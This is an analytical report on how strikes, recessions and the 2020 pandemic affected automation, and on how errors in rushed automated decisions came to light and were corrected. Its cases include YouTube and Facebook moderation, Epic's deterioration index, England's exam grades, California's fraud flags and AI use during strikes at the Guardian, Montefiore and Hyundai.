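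Having a works council most affected whether workers stayed when replacements were easy to find. When replacements were scarce, workers were about equally likely to stay with or without one, presumably because employers wanted to keep them anyway. The type of shock therefore probably affects oversight. Employers who automate during a shortage have good reason to keep people who know the job and can tell when the machine is doing it badly, while those who automate during a strike or after mass dismissals may already have lost them.

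If the *Transfer* study is right, strikes also go with faster automation in the countries where workers have the least formal say in how firms introduce machines. There, one would expect less of the training and retention that Findeisen and colleagues found. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing machines that firms installed after a strike with those they installed in quieter times.

### Robots can change unions and strikes

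All of these comparisons have to account for the possibility that robots affect labor relations. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, combined a large social survey with census data to estimate union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in a region's exposure to robots lowered the share of workers in unions by about a third of a standard deviation, mainly because jobs moved from heavily unionized industries to others. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that bought the robots.

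*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) found a similar effect in the United States between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the number of union members in a congressional district by about 700. Balcázar used the spread of robots in European countries that adopted them earlier to separate the effect of robots from other changes in a district. The theory is that a strike costs an automated employer less, so a union has less to offer its members.

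If robots weaken unions, a simple comparison will understate any tendency of strong unions to encourage the use of robots. This supports Presidente's case, since the positive link appears despite that effect. It may also partly explain why the results are weaker for union membership than for legal rights, which robots can't change so easily.

Automation could affect strikes in either direction. Balcázar found that robots had no effect on the number of strikes, but a plan to automate can provoke one. Belloc and colleagues cite Caprettini and Voth (2020), who found that labor-saving machines caused unrest in England in the 1830s. The threat of a machine can also end a strike, in which case the records show neither a long dispute nor a new robot.

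Presidente used strikes from before the robots arrived. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a firm may already have been planning to buy robots when its workers went on strike, and the workers may have known.

### Recessions

A recession is a different kind of shock because it makes workers easier to find, so the price argument implies less automation. But a factory with few orders loses little by stopping the line to reorganize, and a firm already dismissing people can choose not to replace them.

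Jaimovich and Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), found that essentially all the American jobs lost since the 1980s in work that consists largely of set procedures, such as clerical and assembly work, were lost during downturns. This pattern suggests that automation arrives in bursts. However, Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015), found that mid-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to recessions, partly because so many of them are in volatile industries such as construction. Losses of these jobs in a recession are therefore not necessarily caused by automation.

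In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Graetz and Michaels looked beyond the United States, examining 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. After recent recessions, employment did not recover more slowly in industries that relied on routine tasks or were more exposed to robots. It should have recovered more slowly there if recessions generally caused a burst of automation that replaced workers.

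The strongest evidence that recessions speed up automation comes from job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), used online advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that the Great Recession hit hard with cities it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities became more likely to ask for education, experience and computer skills, with a difference of about 5 percentage points for education. Cities and firms that raised their requirements the most also tended to invest more in equipment.

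Modestino, Shoag and Ballance found in *Upskilling* (2020) that employers ask for more when workers are plentiful, which could explain the higher requirements. But this effect should fade as unemployment falls, and in Hershbein and Kahn's data the gap between cities was still there at the end of 2015. The recession therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on how firms worked, although job advertisements show only what kind of person employers wanted, not what the machines did.

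Institutions may matter here as well. Van Overbeke's article finds that cooperative institutions seem to influence how quickly industries add robots during recessions.

### The pandemic jump that mostly didn't come

In 2020 many economists expected Covid-19 to speed up automation because it made human contact dangerous and caused a deep recession. Using monthly household survey data, Ding and Saenz Molina (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found in *Forced Automation by COVID-19?* that jobs machines could do lost more employment than other jobs in the first months of the pandemic. They warned that some of the losses might be permanent. These losses alone don't show that machines replaced workers, however, because a restaurant that closes dismisses its cashiers even if it hasn't automated their work.

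Sedik and Yoo, in *Pandemics and Automation* (2021), studied earlier epidemics, including SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009. They found that robot adoption sped up afterwards, particularly when many people had fallen ill and the economy had shrunk. There have been few such epidemics, and swine flu arrived during a global recession, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the recession.

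Counts from the International Federation of Robotics allow a rough check on the predictions. American employers installed about 40,000 industrial robots in 2018, the earlier peak, and 31,000 in 2020. Installations rose to 35,000 in 2021 and almost 40,000 in 2022, a year of severe labor shortages, then fell to about 34,000 in 2024. Worldwide, they jumped from about 384,000 in 2020 to 517,000 in 2021, but most of the increase came from China, where the government had been promoting robots for years.

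These totals don't show what would have happened without the pandemic. Perhaps American installations would otherwise have kept falling, as they had in 2019. Still, the lasting surge that people had predicted didn't happen. This fits the argument that firms put off expensive purchases when they don't know how long a disruption will last. Robots, like automatic elevators, also take too long to install to help a firm through a lockdown.

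### What robot counts leave out

There is little strike data, especially for the countries where the *Transfer* study finds that strikes slow automation. The Netherlands had only about seven strikes in the first three months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Which countries have the most strikes in the EU* (2026). A few disputes more or less can completely change such a country's ranking. Researchers may soon have more data, since preliminary figures from the European Trade Union Institute suggest that 2025 will be the EU's record year for strikes since 1991. Most existing studies cover only years before 2020, so they offer little evidence of how employers respond to strikes now that they can buy capable AI.

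Injury records give some indication of whether the robots were safe, which a robot count doesn't show. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2020), found that work injuries fell in American areas more exposed to robots, which is some evidence that industrial robots were ready for the jobs firms gave them. But they also found more deaths from drugs and alcohol in those areas, and they didn't separate robots that firms bought in a hurry from the rest.

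The measure of AI use is even cruder. The survey that Belloc and colleagues used asked managers whether their workplace used data analytics to improve its processes, so a manager would answer yes whether or not anybody checked the results.

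## Automated decisions rushed into use in the 2020 pandemic

Software, unlike robots, could help during a lockdown because many organizations already used it alongside their staff and could hand a decision over to it by changing a procedure. In 2020, video platforms, hospitals and public agencies did this within weeks or months, and some later published figures on the results.

### YouTube's choice between removing too little and too much

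In March 2020 the big platforms sent home their content moderators, who decide which posts break the rules and take them down, and many couldn't do the job remotely. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* gives several reasons: some moderators lacked the equipment, the companies worried about users' privacy, and contractors would have had to look at disturbing material without proper psychological support, sometimes with children in the house. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube announced that software would do more of the work and make more mistakes.

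YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos for people to review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of these videos every quarter. The software therefore raised many false alarms even in normal times, but they did little damage as long as a person watched the video before YouTube removed it.

With few reviewers left, YouTube let its software remove videos that nobody had checked, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Removing only as many videos as the remaining staff could check would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. They included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

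YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, about 87 percent more than the 6.1 million Tubefilter (2020) gives for the previous quarter, though YouTube said the number had more than doubled. The previous quarter was also unusually low, about two million removals below normal according to WARC (2020), a marketing research company. Neowin (2020) reports 8,988,500 removals from April to June 2019, so the increase over a year was only 27 percent.

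Before the pandemic, software already found most of the videos that YouTube removed. In the pandemic quarter, it was the first to detect 95 percent of removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. The main change was that software now also made many of the final decisions.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to MyJoyOnline (2020). YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, compared with a quarter before. That comes to about 163,000 restored videos, up from about 41,000.

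This doesn't mean that half of all the removals were wrong, because people appealed fewer than 3 percent of them. Let a be the share of removals that people appealed, w the share of those that were wrong, and u the share that were wrong among removals nobody appealed. The overall error rate is then

E = a·w + (1 − a)·u.

In this quarter a was about 0.029 and w was 0.5, so the appealed videos add about 1.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. The rest depends on u, which the published figures don't include. The overall error rate was about 1.4 percent if u was zero, 11 percent if u was 10 percent, and 50 percent if u was 50 percent.

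There are reasons to think u was lower than w. Spammers rarely appeal, and people who know they broke a rule have less reason to. But people also leave wrong removals unappealed. About three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many of their owners may not have noticed or cared. Some may not have known how to appeal.

People appealed about 2.7 percent of removals before the change and 2.9 percent after it, so appeals rose mostly because removals did. The jump in the share reinstated suggests that removals became less accurate, though part of it could come from a change in who appealed.

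YouTube could have measured the error rate by having people check a random sample of removed videos. A sample of 2,000 would have given an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points. Appeals would still have missed harmful videos that the software left up, since nobody appeals against those.

### YouTube's safeguards and the return of reviewers

YouTube normally gives a channel a *strike* for breaking the rules, and repeated strikes can close it. During the emergency it stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. A wrongly removed video therefore cost its owner some days or weeks offline but usually didn't endanger the channel. This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because it protected people from the mistakes that were hardest to undo. (It also gave owners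 less reason to appeal, which makes appeals an even worse guide to the error rate.)

Manheim and Homewood would call this a shift from control to oversight, because people now corrected mistaken removals afterward instead of preventing them. The delay could matter even if YouTube eventually restored the video, since a warning about a local outbreak, for example, is much less useful three weeks late.

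In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers. He said people make more nuanced decisions in areas such as hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation, and that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". YouTube still relied mainly on software for detection, as it had before the pandemic, but after a six-month trial without the usual checks, it was not convinced that it could do without them.

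### Facebook removed less where it needed people most

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020. The table shows how many posts it acted on in each quarter of that year. The figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) and from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, both by Guy Rosen (2020), the Facebook vice president responsible for this work.

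| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | About 1 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

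Rosen explains that Facebook relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. Their decisions also help improve the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies, so losing reviewers made the software less effective. The Instagram figures returned to their old level as reviewers came back, which makes this explanation more likely than a drop in what people posted.

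Facebook's own suicide and self-injury figure, which is not in the table, is harder to interpret. It fell from 5 million at the end of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Reviewers didn't go home until March, so their absence can explain only a small part of the first drop.

Hate speech removals, however, increased because Facebook had been extending its detection software to more languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, which it might have done without the pandemic. The figures also don't measure how often Facebook was right to remove or otherwise act on a post. In the second quarter it restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6 percent of the posts it acted on under those rules that quarter.

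Facebook often couldn't offer appeals. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, but the company had warned that it probably wouldn't review the post again. It also stopped estimating how much violent content and adult nudity people were still seeing, because it prioritized removing posts. It therefore lost two ways to find its mistakes at a time when it expected to make more.

Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation*, a commentary from that spring, called the change a "forced experiment" and warned that software works less well in less widely spoken languages, which have less training data. The platforms' quarterly totals can't show whether this happened because they combine all languages. Lawfare had asked the companies to preserve their data and open it to researchers.

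### A hospital risk score that hospitals hadn't tested

The Epic Deterioration Index gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of getting much worse. It uses age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments, and updates the score every 15 minutes. Epic built it before Covid-19 existed, but in April 2020 dozens of hospitals were using it on Covid-19 patients while still testing whether it worked for them, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Doctors said they couldn't wait for a validation process that can take months or years.

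In May Epic (2020) announced that 21 organizations were using the index for more than 16,000 Covid-19 patients and that a study at six health systems had shown it to be effective. At one of them, Parkview Health, the score showed a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40 percent of cases where a patient needed a ventilator. Epic presented this as a success, but staff may have had no such warning in more than half of the cases.

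Even in its best case, the University of Michigan's hospital, Michigan Medicine, expected three times as many patients as it had beds. It planned a field hospital for stable patients on an indoor running track and had to decide whom to send there. Two weeks before the planned opening, it chose the Epic index to help flag patients at risk, according to *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter, 2021).

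Michigan's researchers tested the index during the pandemic. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* covers 392 Covid-19 hospitalizations between March 9 and May 20, 2020, all of which began outside intensive care. In 103, the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The researchers compared these outcomes with the scores from before the patient got worse.

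They measured overall accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the index gives a higher score to a patient who gets worse than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The index's AUC was 0.79, and its predictions did not differ by race or sex.

A hospital also needs a threshold at which staff act. At 68.8, the high-risk threshold the researchers examined, the index flagged 14 percent of the patients. Of those flagged, 74 percent got much worse, typically 24 hours after first reaching the threshold. But the index flagged only 39 percent of all the patients who got much worse.

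| | Got much worse | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 68.8 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Never reached 68.8 | 63 | 274 | 337 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

A high score was therefore a good reason to watch a patient closely, but about one in five unflagged patients also got much worse. Overstretched staff could easily make the mistake of checking them less often.

The researchers also looked for a score below which patients could safely be moved. About 90 percent of the patients who stayed below it never needed intensive care. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, told Reuter that the team didn't think this was enough to base a decision on, though the hospital might have used the threshold if patients had far outnumbered beds, which never happened. The study doesn't show whether the score helped any patient, because that depends on what doctors and nurses did with it.

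Michigan could test the index quickly because it had been calculating scores since 2018 without using them in its clinical protocols. A hospital that started calculating them in March 2020 had no earlier scores to test.

### How many hospitals used such tools

Reuter, a journalist at MedCity News, contacted 80 American hospitals in early 2021. Of the 26 that answered, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. Larger hospitals and academic centers used them more often. Since two thirds of the hospitals didn't answer, these figures can't show how common the tools were nationally.

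Hospitals used predictive models for a range of decisions. The Cleveland Clinic used them to predict who was most likely to test positive while tests were scarce, and later which patients most needed daily contact at home. Most of the hospitals in the survey didn't tell patients when a model was involved in their care. None of the models hospitals had developed themselves had clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which didn't require it for most software that advises clinicians.

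Several hospitals, including Duke Health and UC San Francisco Health, refused to use prediction models. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, worried that a model that suited last month's conditions might not suit next month's. Stanford spent several months testing its own model against patients from Utah, then shelved it because cases were falling. Testing used up the time in which the model would have been useful, which is the strongest argument for skipping such tests in an emergency. But Stanford also had few Covid-19 patients to learn from during those months.

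### Hundreds of new models, few of them fit for use

Researchers also rushed to build new models for Covid-19. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) counted 66 by April 7, 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The reviewers rated every model at high or unclear *risk of bias*, meaning that the way it was built or tested could make it look better than it was, and recommended none for use.

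More time and data helped only a little. In the final version of the review, from 2022, Wynants and colleagues assessed 606 models, or tests of models, that predicted how Covid-19 would affect people. They rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. Two thirds of the 606 used too small a sample. Even among those at low risk of bias, a measure equivalent to the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers first built a model but from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on new patients.

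Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, discarded most as irrelevant or too poorly documented, and studied 61 in detail. None of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use. The X-ray models had reported accuracies of 88 to 99 percent, so a hospital that judged them by reported accuracy alone would have thought them excellent.

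Several research teams made the basic mistake of comparing X-rays of adults with Covid-19 to X-rays of children without it, so a model could score well by learning to tell adults from children. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported testing their model on patients from a different source than the training data, and one of those tests used images the model had already trained on.

These reviews cover published models, most of which probably never reached a patient, and contain little information about what hospitals did. But about 40 percent of the newly developed models in the final Wynants review were available in a form clinicians could use, such as an online calculator, and only a clinician's own caution prevented their use. For nearly all of them, the delay was due to the technology not being ready.

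Testing was possible even in an emergency. QCovid, one of the few models that Wynants and colleagues found to perform adequately, estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19 or being hospitalised with it. Its developers built it from the health records of about six million adults in England and tested it on those of about two million others. In February 2021 the government used it to add 1.7 million people to the list of people advised to stay at home. QCovid's developers had the advantage of a national health service with linked records, which most others lacked.

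### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams. Students still needed grades because universities in England choose students largely by their A-level results. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade they expected each student to get and to rank the students within each subject. Teachers tend to predict grades that are too high, so Ofqual built a statistical model to bring the results into line with earlier years.

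For each subject in each school, the model calculated the share of students who should get each grade:

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the previous three years, q is the share expected from the 2020 students' earlier exam results, p is the share expected from the previous students' earlier results, and r is the fraction of the 2020 students whose earlier results were on record.

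In an invented example, a history class has 20 students, and 10 percent of the school's past history students got an A. Based on earlier results, 25 percent of the new students would be expected to get an A, compared with 20 percent of the past students. If all the records are available, the model gives 10 + 25 − 20 = 15 percent, or three students. If the teachers gave six students an A, the fourth, fifth and sixth in the ranking get a B. Their own work could not change this, because the model used teachers' grades only for small classes. Those grades stood in classes of five or fewer and were combined with the model's results in classes of up to about 15.

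When the results came out on August 13, Ofqual had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' A-level grades, about 280,000, and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5 percent of all grades fell by two or more. The share of A grades and above rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before at private schools, which have more small classes, and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

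Nobody knows what the students would have got in an exam, so the 39.1 percent isn't an error rate. Many of the teachers' grades were too high. They would have given 38 percent of entries an A or better, compared with 25 percent in 2019. The model kept national results stable, as Ofqual intended, but it wasn't a fair way to judge a strong student at a school with weak results.

Ofqual had warnings. In July a committee of MPs asked it to publish the model so others could examine it, but Ofqual released the full details only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in the spring, but they refused to join because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. On August 11 the Scottish government withdrew its own adjusted grades after lowering about 125,000 results.

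Only schools could appeal a grade, and only on narrow grounds such as faulty data. The government promised at the last minute that students could use their practice exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on August 15 but withdrew them within hours. On August 17, after four days of protests, Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. GCSE results weren't due until August 20, so the younger students taking those exams never received the lowered grades.

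This corrected the grades, but universities had already given away places. The admissions service estimated that about 15,000 students now met the conditions of a first-choice university that had turned them down, and some of them had to wait a year.

### California's fraud flags

California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, received millions of claims in the spring of 2020. A new federal program let many people claim without proof of earlier wages, and the department relaxed its own checks to pay people faster. Criminals exploited this, some by filing claims in prisoners' names. The department later put the fraud at about $20 billion.

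Late in 2020 the department hired the company Thomson Reuters to run old claims through fraud-detection software. According to a 2022 report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, the software marked about 1.1 million of 10 million claims as suspicious, and the department stopped paying them around the turn of the year. At least 600,000 of them, more than half, turned out to be legitimate. (News reports at the time gave 1.4 million, the total number of claims that the department had suspended.)

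This figure is a better measure of accuracy than YouTube's appeals, because everyone who wanted their money back had to prove their identity, not just the few who chose to complain. It is still a minimum, because some honest claimants probably gave up or couldn't get through the online identity check, and the state would have no way to tell them from criminals. It also doesn't show how much fraud the software missed among the other 8.9 million claims.

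The department corrected its mistakes one claim at a time. From January 2021 it asked people to verify their identity through a private company, ID.me, and paid those who succeeded. Many waited weeks or months without income. The department's phone lines had been so overloaded in 2020 that most callers never reached anyone. A legal settlement in July 2021 led it to keep paying many existing claimants while it investigated them.

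The department could have checked a few hundred flagged claims by hand before it stopped any payments. If more than half were legitimate, that check would have revealed the problem within days. The pressure on the department at that point came from headlines about fraud, and claimants bore the consequences of wrong flags.

### Who noticed the errors, and who could object

| | How the errors came to light | Who could object | How people put them right |
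|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube removals | Owners saw them at once, and YouTube published figures within months | The video's owner | Staff reviewed appeals |
| Facebook removals | Partly through the company's own figures in August | Almost nobody | Facebook restored some posts itself |
| Epic index | Researchers compared scores with outcomes | Usually nobody, since most hospitals didn't tell patients | Doctors could ignore the score |
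| England's exam grades | Students and schools saw them on the first morning | Schools, on narrow grounds | Ofqual dropped the lowered grades after four days |
| California's fraud flags | Claimants saw their payments stop, but the total came out later | The claimant, by proving identity | The state resumed payments case by case |

The exam grades lasted the shortest time, although they were not the most dangerous of these decisions, because every student got a result on the same morning, had a teacher's grade to compare it with, and had parents who could vote. California's claimants had a harder time getting attention because each knew that their own payment had stopped, but not that hundreds of thousands of others had too.

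The stakes were highest in hospitals, where errors were also hardest to see. If a patient with a low score suddenly got worse, it looked like any other sudden decline, and only a study such as Michigan's could show a pattern. The index did leave the decision to a doctor, who could also see the patient, but how much this protects patients depends on whether the doctor has time to disagree.

All of these ways to object worked only against things the software wrongly did, such as removing a video, lowering a grade or stopping a payment. Nobody could appeal when it left a harmful video up or failed to send a warning, and the people harmed often did not know that software was involved.

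### What stayed in use

England abandoned its grading model. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it used teachers' grades, and exams returned in 2022. The generous grades of 2020 were harder to reverse, and Ofqual took until 2023 to bring A-level results back to about their 2019 level. California kept the identity checks. In January 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the Thomson Reuters software.

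The Epic index also stayed in use, and it has turned out to be about as accurate as Epic reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies covering 542,983 hospital stays and found an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The hospitals that relied on it untested in 2020 were partly lucky, since Epic's sepsis model had also done well in the company's tests but averaged only 0.65.

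Results also varied widely around the average. The index's AUC was as high as 0.85 at one hospital, while the three results for Covid-19 patients alone ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. A warning is also less likely to be correct where few patients get worse. In a study of surgical patients at seven hospitals, only 14 percent of those who reached a score of 54 deteriorated, compared with 74 percent of those above Michigan's higher threshold. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently first, as Michigan had been doing since 2018.

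The University of Michigan has since built a replacement for the Epic index that anyone can inspect. According to the university's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard*, the new model was more than 21 percent more accurate than the Epic index at 12 other hospital centers. The emergency had led hospitals to depend on a formula they couldn't see, which gave at least one of them a reason to develop its own.

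The return of human reviewers in 2020 partly reversed the platforms' handover of content review to machines, but the handover is now going much further without an emergency to force it. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 AI was doing half of the content review at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta aimed to raise this to more than 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

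The technology is also much better than it was in 2020. In Meta's latest tests, its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts and found 10 percent more real violations. But Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. Some remaining teams have half their former staff. Both accounts could be true, since average accuracy can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse, and Meta now has fewer people who would notice.

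## AI in strikes, staff shortages and emergencies since 2024

Unlike an automatic elevator, software can go into use during a strike. A newspaper can start using a headline-writing tool on the first morning, and a hospital can introduce new paperwork software before its striking nurses return. Employers have begun doing this since 2024, but only a handful of cases are documented, and in most of them the two sides disagree about what the software did.

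### The Guardian's headlines

In December 2024 nearly 500 journalists at The Guardian struck for four days against the sale of The Observer, its Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, a smaller company. Managers put out a skeleton website and newspaper. According to *Reform needed at the Guardian*, London Freelance Branch's account of a union meeting, staff discovered afterwards that managers had used an AI tool called Headline Helper. The union representative Tom Davies told the meeting that this broke an agreement to consult staff and readers before any rollout of AI. The labor lawyers Vogt and Subasinghe write that strikers had already noticed some "weird" headlines.

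*As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) repeats a wider allegation that managers used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe photographs for screen-reader users, and adds that management disputes the details.

An odd headline does little harm and an editor can fix it online in seconds, but someone has to notice it first, and the people who normally would were on strike. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time journalists spend checking AI's work a "verification tax". During a strike, fewer people are available to do this checking.

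The four-day strike probably did not speed up The Guardian's use of AI after it ended. At the time, the paper's policy barred generative AI from producing text or images for direct publication, except in special circumstances. In March 2026 the paper began to allow limited uses, including suggested photo descriptions, which the union had objected to 15 months earlier. A person must oversee the tool, and a senior editor must give explicit permission. But Reuters and the BBC were also bringing AI into daily use for their own reasons. Reuters now publishes some financial alerts within six to eight seconds, and the BBC uses AI to summarize articles and put local stories into its house style.

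A month before the Guardian strike, technology staff at The New York Times walked out on the day before the US presidential election. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, publicly offered to help the publisher keep its election coverage available. 404 Media's *Perplexity AI Offers to Help New York Times With Tech Union Strike* noted that it was unclear what service he meant. Srinivas later said that he was offering technical support on a busy day and did not intend to replace journalists or engineers with AI. Vogt and Subasinghe point out that technical support was the strikers' job. Perplexity saw the strike as a sales opportunity, but there is no sign that the Times accepted the offer.

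### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

The best-documented case is at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. In January 2026 about 15,000 New York nurses began the largest nurses' strike in the city's history. It lasted 41 days at Montefiore. Twelve of the nurses who returned in February worked in utilization review. They read patients' files and showed insurers that the care was medically necessary, so that the hospital would be paid.

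When the nurses returned, they had to use Datavant, a tool that speeds up sending patient information to insurers. Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026) reports that they thought it was there to clear the strike backlog. When the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it. On May 28 the hospital wrote to all twelve that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026).

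Montefiore denies replacing the nurses with Datavant and calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, recalled managers saying that Datavant wasn't actually AI, though the company's website describes an AI platform. She also recalled them saying that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer, but it wasn't clear to her whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

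The order of events fits a forced trial followed by lock-in. The strike created a backlog, the hospital introduced a tool, and the tool stayed after the backlog had gone. But it is unproven that the strike caused or hastened the change. The nurses are guessing that the backlog led to the tool, and Montefiore may have chosen Datavant before the strike. The date of the contract would settle much of this.

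Nobody has published a comparison of the software's work with the nurses'. Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, had been at Montefiore for 39 years and said that most of the cases were complex and didn't fit a template. According to TechSpot, the work also included discussions of medication changes and discharge planning. The hospital will notice errors that lead an insurer to refuse payment, because they cost it money. It has less reason to notice when a patient goes home too early because nobody argued for another day, and the twelve nurses who left were the people best placed to spot such cases.

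### Hyundai: the robots came first

At Hyundai Motor in South Korea, a plan to automate helped cause a strike. Early in 2026 Hyundai announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. The first robots would start work in the US state of Georgia in 2028, sorting parts into order for the assembly line. Hyundai expects them to assemble components by 2030.

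In June, more than 86 percent of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). Pay was a large part of the dispute, with the union seeking a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, but it had added a demand for guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* reports that the union also wanted formal negotiations before any robots arrived.

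Hyundai workers struck for 60 hours, including their first full-day strike in ten years. The company lost about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales to the stoppages, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). In the tentative agreement of August 25, the company promised to share information about new technology and to work with the union in responding to changes in the industry. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) reports 500 new production jobs over two years. The union agreed that robotics and AI were essential to the company's survival.

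The 2026 strike clearly didn't cause Hyundai's robot plan, though a researcher counting strikes and robots in 2030 might conclude that it did if thousands of robots followed. The strike could still speed up or slow down their introduction. Under the holdup argument, losses on the scale of 2.3 trillion won make robots more attractive, but the agreement gives workers more chance to slow them down. Hyundai is starting in a new American factory where the Korean union has no members, though such a factory would be a natural place to start in any case.

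### Strikes also win limits

Strikes have probably done more to restrict AI than to bring it in, at least in written contracts. In 2023 striking Hollywood writers and actors won contract terms on the use of generative AI. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. Brice (2024) recounts in *The dockworkers’ strike ends for now* that their existing contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and protections for workers. The union wanted stronger wording. The contract it ratified in February 2025 kept the ban on fully automated equipment.

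Unions made such bargains before AI. In 1959 nearly 500,000 American steelworkers struck, partly to keep a contract clause that required management to be more open about new machinery that would cut jobs or hours, and they kept it. In 1960 West Coast dockworkers instead let employers bring in machines as they wished in return for retirement and other benefits. California's ports were later the first to move cargo with driverless vehicles, which eliminated hundreds of jobs.

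Montefiore's nurses won a clause on AI in the strike that preceded the layoffs. According to *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026), it applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines patient care, and it requires the hospital to meet the union to avoid those effects. The nurses have filed a grievance, saying that no meeting took place. Hospital executives reply that the clause may not apply because they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses.

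The nurses' clause is weaker than the dockworkers', because it entitles them to a meeting rather than a veto. It also depends on a definition of AI, and an employer that buys a service from another company can claim not to know whether the service meets it. A clause that covered any software taking over a member's work would avoid that argument. Not knowing how a system works is also an odd defense for a hospital to offer, because it can hardly oversee a system it doesn't understand.

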